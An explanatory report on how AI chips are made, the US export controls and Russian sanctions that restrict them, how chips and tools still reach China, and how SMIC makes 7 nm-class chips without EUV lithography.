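# Chip self-sufficiency in China and Russia and the competition to build frontier AI

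## How AI chips are made and why they limit frontier AI

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specialises in the large matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the work of a modern AI model. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Chinese company Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative, Ascend. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. The amount of calculation the chips supply, called compute, limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve. China's leading developers have repeatedly named compute as a core constraint on competing with American developers, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a survey of the AI supply chain.

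No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. These chips depend on American design software, Dutch machines for printing circuits, Taiwanese factories and mostly South Korean memory, and the suppliers' governments can block sales. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking machines in stages, most sharply since October 2022. Western sanctions have cut Russia off since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries are now trying to design and make their own chips, and how far each can get depends on which steps still require foreign suppliers.

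### From design software to server

Engineers design and check chips in electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a circuit must do into a layout that a factory can print. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%, while the market researcher TrendForce put it at 74% for 2024. The United States is much stronger in chip design than in manufacturing, with 51% of global design and 10% of wafer fabrication, according to industry data reported by the trade outlet Evertiq (2025).

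Like most chip designers, Nvidia sends its finished designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Analysts often credit it with about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC's closest Chinese counterpart is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

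A foundry starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon 12 inches across, and builds circuits on them in layers. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and a developing bath washes away the parts marked for removal. An etching machine then cuts into the film where the photoresist is gone. Inspection tools look for defects and check that the new layer lines up with the one below. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, making the transistors first and then the wiring above them. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are the leading makers of deposition and etching machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is their main rival. KLA, another American firm, leads in inspection. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist.

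Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be, because light of a shorter wavelength prints smaller features. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and export restrictions have kept them out of China (Tom's Hardware, *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*). SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light, and prints its densest layers in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error.

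Manufacturers name each generation of their technology after a process node, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number used to correspond to a length on the chip, but it is now only a label. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that the tightest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeat every 32.5 nm. SMIC's customers and analysts class N+3 as 7 nm, yet its wire spacing is finer than that of Intel's 18A, which is nominally a 1.8 nm process. N+3 still has 38% fewer transistors per unit of area than 18A, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026). Transistor density is usually the better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the figure for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs.

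The factory cuts each finished wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. One wafer gives dozens of AI dies and, Epoch AI estimates, costs about $20,000 at TSMC's 3 nm node. Dust or misaligned layers ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. A low yield raises the cost of each working die. Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect, and AI dies are among the largest made. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights therefore treats SMIC's success with a small phone processor as weak evidence about data-centre chips, for which it expects low yields on the same process. Huawei seems to have allowed for this problem by making its dies smaller. The two logic dies in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, measured about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the 2026 Ascend 950 measure about 400 each. Epoch AI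 thinks yield at SMIC is the likely reason.

The logic die does the arithmetic but has room for very little data, so the model is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with vertical connections running through the silicon. Stacking allows a much wider path to the processor, 1,024 bits compared with 64 for an ordinary computer's memory, according to Stanford CS149's *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025). By Rhodium Group's figures, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea hold roughly 85% of the HBM market and Micron of the United States holds the rest. China's leading memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is only starting to produce HBM in volume.

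The logic and memory chips then go into one package. The usual method places them side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), goes into virtually all high-end AI chips. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell GPU combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM in one package. A packaging failure can waste working dies and memory. On Epoch AI's assumptions, turning a finished wafer into finished chips takes two to three months, with one to four weeks for testing and cutting and about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests. For chips in general, specialist firms do much of the packaging and testing. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, lists ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China as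 the leaders. Packaging and testing is one of the steps at which China is strongest.

Finally, manufacturers mount the packages on boards together with ordinary processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta dominate this work. The product is often a whole rack. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 GPUs in a scale-up domain, a group whose network is fast enough for the GPUs to work almost as one machine.

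### Training and inference

AI developers use these machines for training and inference. Training produces the model by processing enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips at once. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes far less calculation than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that the total is large.

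How long either job takes depends on how fast the chips calculate and on how fast data can reach them. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reduce this to two divisions:

time for arithmetic = operations needed ÷ operations per second

time for moving data = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually do arithmetic and read data from memory at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two and at most as long as both combined. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU that the industry still uses as a standard for comparison, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. It must therefore do roughly 300 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

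Inference often falls far short of that. A simple model whose weights fill 67 gigabytes at one byte each writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token requires every weight. An H100 needs 20 milliseconds to read the weights from memory and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic on them, so a faster logic die would not speed up the answer. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. At around 150 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. But the chip must also read stored data about each user's conversation, which cannot be shared between users. Memory bandwidth therefore tends to limit this stage of inference, called decode. The stage before it, prefill, in which the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, depends more on arithmetic speed.

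Training is also limited by the links between chips. No single chip could finish training in a useful time, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results to stay synchronized, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes. Each added chip shortens the calculation but lengthens the exchange, until the chips spend more time waiting for each other than calculating. The links are also slower over longer distances. In Nvidia's current racks, a GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to GPUs in the same rack but only 100 to those in other racks.

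Inference is easier than training to move to weaker chips because developers can split it into many separate pieces. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, while Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia's chips for training.

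### Adding up unlike chips

A company's or country's total compute is the number of chips it has multiplied by the performance of each. Since chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's arithmetic throughput by that of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the throughput of an H100, so a million of them count as roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

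Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so moderate shortfalls in both combine into a large one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 and that each will have about a seventh of the performance, which leaves Huawei roughly 25 times behind in compute. A chip's performance depends on transistor density, the area of silicon in each package and the speed of the memory, while the number of chips depends on wafer capacity, yield and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A country can make up for weaker chips by producing more of them only if its factories have spare capacity.

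The H100-equivalent counts only arithmetic speed, which matters for the comparison with China. The 950DT, a version of Huawei's Ascend 950, reads 4 terabytes a second from its memory. It equals half an H100 by arithmetic speed but about 1.2 H100s by memory bandwidth, which may be the more useful measure for decode. The H100-equivalent also ignores how far chips fall short of their claimed peak speed. Austin and colleagues estimate that even an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

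### Three meanings of self-sufficiency

Politicians and companies use "self-sufficiency" to mean three different things. With domestic design, a country's engineers design the chip, but a factory anywhere in the world may make it. With domestic manufacture, a factory at home makes the chip but may use foreign machines and materials. The most demanding is a domestic toolchain, where the machines and materials also come from home.

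Huawei's Ascend 950 passes the test of domestic design and, at least for its logic dies, the test of domestic production, since Huawei designed it and SMIC makes those dies in China. It fails the test of a domestic toolchain. SMIC makes the dies by stretching its existing foreign equipment to the limit, according to the journal American Affairs, and that equipment needs foreign spare parts and maintenance. Without them the machines would degrade and eventually fail, Rhodium Group warns, and foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market. The 950's predecessor, the 910C, passed only the design test, since a teardown found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

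Even domestic chip design relies on foreign electronic design automation (EDA) software. In 2025 the US government reportedly told the three big suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence. It relented within weeks, and TrendForce notes that the suppliers' Chinese competitors still lag.

Public claims of self-sufficiency seldom make clear whether the machines in the factories are domestic too. *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state newspaper Global Times, describes an AI chip by the Chinese firm MetaX as the product of "an entirely domestic manufacturing process". That phrase could apply to a Chinese factory that uses Dutch and American machines or to one that uses none. The difference matters because a country with its own factories can withstand a ban on chip sales for as long as its machines keep running, but only a domestic toolchain protects it from a ban on machines,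 parts and repairs.

China has many chip designers but too little advanced manufacturing. Fifteen Chinese chipmakers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity at nodes below 7 nm as SMIC and Huawei together have at 7 nm. In quality, *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (CEIAS, 2026) puts China three to five years behind TSMC in logic and three to four years behind the leaders in memory. Russia is much further behind. Its first lithography machine for 130 nm chips, a technology about 25 years old, is a prototype still in internal tests (Shilov, 2026, *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*).

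## What the export controls and sanctions block, and what still gets through

The United States wrote most of the rules that cut China off from advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes them in the Export Administration Regulations, and suppliers need a BIS licence to ship anything the rules cover. Some rules cover certain goods sent to any buyer in China, while others cover buyers on a blacklist called the Entity List. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines, and almost every chip factory uses some of these.

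### Controls on China by type of good

| Good or service | Date | Legal instrument | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 2019 | Dutch export licence, which the government let lapse | All EUV machines |
| AI chips | October 2022, revised October 2023 | US rule on advanced computing (item 3A090) | Total processing performance of 4,800, or 1,600 for dense chips |
| Chipmaking tools | October 2022, extended 2023 and 2024 | US rules, with separate Dutch and Japanese rules | Tools for logic at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below, flash memory of 128 layers or more |
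| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | US rule (item 3A090.c) | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
| Foreign foundries | 2020 for Huawei, October 2022 for AI chips, January 2025 for customer checks | Foreign direct product rule and foundry due-diligence rule | Chips designed by Huawei; AI chips above the limits; a presumption against dies at 16/14 nm or below |

The Dutch government bans exports of EUV machines to China. SMIC had ordered one from ASML, and in 2019 the government let the export licence lapse under American pressure.

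BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower links. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS replaced the link-speed test in October 2023 with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, which stops suppliers from providing the same computing power with a larger number of small chips. The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement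 to more than 40 countries to make it harder to ship chips to China through third countries.

Export controls on chipmaking tools depend on both what a machine can do and who buys it. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The older NXT:1980i can also print 7 nm chips, but the United States required licences only for sales to selected advanced factories, so other Chinese buyers could still order it.

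The December 2024 rule restricts HBM stacks whose bandwidth per unit area exceeds a limit, which is low enough to cover every generation of HBM then in production. The rule also applies to foreign-made memory, so it binds SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, but Chinese buyers had time to stockpile beforehand.

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, when BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designs. Other Chinese designers could still use TSMC, even at 7 nm, as long as their chips stayed below the AI limits, which TSMC had to judge largely from what the customer told it. Under a January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Enforcement has been in doubt, and a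 member of the US House was still asking the government to enforce the rule in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### Licences and rented chips at the end of 2026

The most important exception is Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and in January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case licensing to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that, between December 2025 and May 2026, officials had cleared almost 900,000 chips made by Nvidia and AMD for shipment to Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).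 If all of them were H200s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 1.8 million Huawei Ascend 950s.

That figure is an upper limit, because it counts approvals rather than deliveries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Weaker chips, which it is still allowed to sell there, brought in $2.4 billion between August and October 2026.

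Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips in the mid-2020s, as operators there built data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

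Under the remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, far too few for a frontier training run. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting the work between sites. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them to such customers.

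Operators that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

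BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023, but the legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was outside its regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user. Many of the firms that rented out chips probably thought it was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House has passed the bill, but it is not law.

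### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

Congress is close to making the controls stricter through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for decades. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips, a step that Beijing denounced (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill the House first passed had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the measures in the final text. Neither chamber has yet voted on that text, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* describes a possible showdown with President Trump.

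The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act deals with chipmaking tools.

The MATCH Act would write existing controls on chipmaking tools into law, so that a president could not relax them alone, and would push the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same controls. The version introduced in April as H.R. 8170, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), names 15 Chinese firms. Five (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) design or make chips, and ten (including NAURA, AMEC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) supply machines to chip factories. The companion bill S. 4281, the US Senate's *Multilateral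 Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), names only the five chip firms.

Both lists appear in a statement of Congress's opinion, which has no legal force. The binding part defines the factories that suppliers may not serve. The House Foreign Affairs Committee narrowed that definition on 22 April, when it approved a new text by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. It covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier defence law. It also covers every Chinese toolmaker and any factory in China that makes advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned plants, so Huawei's own advanced factories would probably still be covered.

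The committee also extended the deadline for allies to adopt equivalent controls from 150 days to 240. If they missed it, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The new text also replaces the original bill's requirement that officials refuse licences with a presumption of refusal, which leaves some room for exceptions.

The MATCH Act covers servicing because China already owns so many foreign machines. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take years to have much effect. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' factories to calibrate tools and replace parts, and that some experts think the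 tools would stop working within a year without this support. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors can still do so. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote software updates, training and troubleshooting.

ChinaTalk also doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer, and Chinese firms can supply some of the parts. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision in the version bound for the defence bill, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban.

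The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November, calling its reach into other countries "unacceptable". Its opposition matters because, to enforce the act against a company like ASML, the US would have to threaten to cut off American parts and technology. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would reduce the company's revenue by 14–15%.

### Sanctions on Russia

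Russia faces a much broader embargo. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began to require licences for nearly all the electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment on its control list, and adopted a policy of refusing most applications. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to the whole country. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced similar controls, and later rounds added ordinary industrial and consumer goods.

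TSMC stopped supplying Russia within days of the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It had made the most advanced Russian-designed chips, including MCST's Elbrus and Baikal Electronics' Baikal processors, at 28 nm and 16 nm. Russia had no factory able to make them. In June 2022 Taiwan restricted exports to Russia of chips with clock speeds above 25 megahertz, a speed that desktop computers passed around 1990.

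The controls on China target the most advanced technology. Chinese companies that are not blacklisted can legally buy phone processors, older chipmaking tools and AI chips below the limits, and most Chinese technology firms can still use Western banks. The controls on Russia are broader and bar Western suppliers from selling it many ordinary chips as well. Britain sanctioned MCST and Baikal Electronics in May 2022, which cut them off from the British chip designer Arm, and since December 2023 the United States has threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's war industry. Newer AI measures, including the remote access rule and the MATCH Act, cover both countries.

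Embargoed goods have still reached Russia through third countries, mostly China and Hong Kong. The Kyiv School of Economics found from trade records that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods used in weapons, including chips, in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. That total includes many cheap, common components, so it is a poor measure of AI hardware imports, which also come through intermediaries.

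### What still gets through

Chipmaking tools are the largest flow to China by value, and most of that trade is legal. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment and services from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the five companies' revenue. The figure is from a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The total is fairly reliable because the toolmakers supplied the data, although the committee did not check it and the companies' financial years differ. It includes tools for both older and advanced chips.

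Allied companies sold much more to blacklisted firms than American ones did. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies already on an American list, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million. These sales were not necessarily illegal. The committee counted firms on any of three US lists, one of which restricts only investment, and Dutch and Japanese companies do not need an American licence for most of their exports.

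BIS approved many sales to listed companies. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment uniquely required for 10 nm chips and below. From 2021 to 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks these approvals were very unlikely to cover advanced tools, but the records it saw did not list the items.

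Chinese chipmakers can also buy through companies not yet on a list. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to firms already listed fell by $900 million, while its sales to all the firms listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee wrote that Lam "may have shifted" business from the first group to substitutes. It inferred this from sales totals, which would look the same if the firms listed later had simply been building factories at the time.

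SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which BIS listed only in December 2024, were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. The committee links all three to a network of factories that works with Huawei. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule that automatically covers any company at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended the rule in November 2025, and the rule is due to return on 10 November 2026 (Edelman (2025), in *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*). Even in force, the rule would not cover firms that cooperate without any shared ownership.

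Export controls on ASML's older NXT:1980i apply only to certain buyers, so other Chinese companies could still order it. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after the Dutch government restricted the better models, and China bought 70% of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024. Buyers said the 1980i machines were for older kinds of chips, but outsiders cannot easily check how many were used that way.

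Huawei obtained a large number of advanced TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on a blacklist. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC traced the die to a design it had manufactured for Sophgo and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Sophgo bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC.

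A second estimate makes the $500 million figure more plausible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, citing government officials. If a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, or four million in total, and about half would work if yields were typical for such large dies. The two estimates agree only under this assumed price and yield, and either could be wrong by a third or more.

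Two million dies would be enough for a million Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. This may explain some of the disagreement over Huawei's production. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips within China in 2025. Another analysis, which the House committee also cites, estimated 800,000 and attributed the extra output to a stockpile of dies that a foundry may have supplied in breach of the controls.

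Smugglers also bring finished Nvidia chips into China, often through shell companies in Southeast Asia that order servers and send them on. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. It relied on press reports, court cases and online resale listings, and its range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed directly. The Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals, found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025, counting only the sales its reporters could trace.

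Court cases and investigations give firmer evidence but cover only suspected smugglers. Since 2024, US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, sent some of them to China. They have not made public how many, if any, it diverted. Purchases as large as Megaspeed's make customs data a poor guide to smuggling, because the same shipment to Southeast Asia could have supplied a local data centre, a Chinese company renting chips there or a smuggler.

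Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips after export was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, with the Chip Security Act close to passing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can locate the chips. This requirement could make future diversion easier to detect, but it would not reveal where chips sold earlier have gone unless their owners also install the software.

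## Making advanced chips in China without EUV lithography

SMIC prints its 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV machines, which focus 193 nm light through a thin film of water on the wafer. TSMC made its original 7 nm chips the same way. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* explains that TSMC adopted EUV for some layers of later versions, N7+ and N6, to reduce the number of steps. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it has pushed the older method further than TSMC needed to.

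### What a single exposure can print

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Chip patterns consist largely of parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is half that distance, roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 depends on things the factory can adjust, such as the angle of the illumination and the design of the mask, the plate that carries the pattern. It cannot physically go below 0.25, and factories work a little above that.

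Immersion DUV, with a k1 of 0.28: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

EUV, with a k1 of 0.32: 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

One immersion exposure can therefore print lines that repeat every 80 nm, and one EUV exposure can print lines that repeat every 26 nm.

Most wiring layers in a 7 nm-class chip are coarse enough to print in one exposure without EUV. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured the 14 wiring layers in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. The wiring repeats every 80 nm or more in the upper ten layers and every 32.5 to 44 nm in the lowest four, which are too fine for one exposure. The transistors are also too fine, with gates every 57 nm and fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, about every 32 nm. SMIC needs multipatterning for these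 few layers, and by the formula an EUV machine could print each of them in one exposure.

### Several steps for one layer

One of N+3's wiring layers has wires every 40 nm, half the distance that a single exposure can manage. The measurements fit a technique called self-aligned double patterning, which works as follows:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines.
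3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall standing on each side of every line.
4. The factory strips away the temporary lines. Two walls remain for each one, so the walls repeat every 40 nm and serve as the template for the wires.

The walls join around the ends of each temporary line and form loops, so the factory needs at least one more exposure to cut the loops into separate wires.

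Quadruple patterning uses the first set of walls as the temporary lines for a second set. N+3's tightest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. SMIC can start with lines 130 nm apart, which its machines can easily print, and halve the distance twice, to 65 nm and then 32.5 nm. The hard parts are then depositing and etching the films evenly and placing the cuts.

These extra steps reduce the number of wafers the same machines can process. A layer that needs one exposure for its lines and another for its cuts takes twice as much lithography time as an ordinary layer. Quadruple patterning adds another round of deposition and etching. It usually needs more cutting exposures too, because cuts less than about 80 nm apart cannot be made in the same exposure.

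Alignment also gets harder. The walls align automatically with the temporary lines, but errors in line width or film thickness make the gaps between the finished wires uneven. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's tightest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, as quadruple patterning would produce. The gaps between them are only about 10 nm, so a cut that is off by more than roughly 5 nm damages the neighbouring wire or leaves part of its own wire in place.

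A factory can instead print half the wires, etch them and then print the other half in between. If the second exposure is misaligned, every other wire shifts. A commenter on the chip industry forum SemiWiki links the lowest yield forecasts for SMIC to this approach. The commenter describes self-aligned quadruple patterning as simpler, but suited mainly to long, regular lines.

Small losses at each step add up. If an advanced process needs 50 extra steps and each one ruins 0.1% of the dies, the factory loses about 5% of its output, or about 22% if each step ruins 0.5%. An analyst at TechInsights, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its very tight wiring.

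### SMIC's processes from N+2 to N+4

SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, so outsiders learn about them mostly from teardowns. TechInsights found SMIC's first 7 nm features in a Bitcoin-mining chip (*SMIC's Next Generation Process*). The most advanced SMIC process it had seen before was 14 nm. SMIC's second version, N+2, appeared in late 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

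Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, small blocks of transistors arranged in rows. A cell's height and the distance between its gates largely determine how many transistors fit into a square millimetre.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 |
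| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 108 |

The figures are from Ahmad and Wagner, except the density of N+2, which follows from its cell size if its cells hold the same circuits. All the figures are for the densest cells a process allows, and a finished chip has a lower density than this. TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs, reaches 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

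SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV, partly because SMIC places the electrical contact directly above each transistor's gate instead of beside it. This placement makes the cells shorter but the process harder to control. N+3's fins are also taller and narrower than N6's, which helps the gate control the current.

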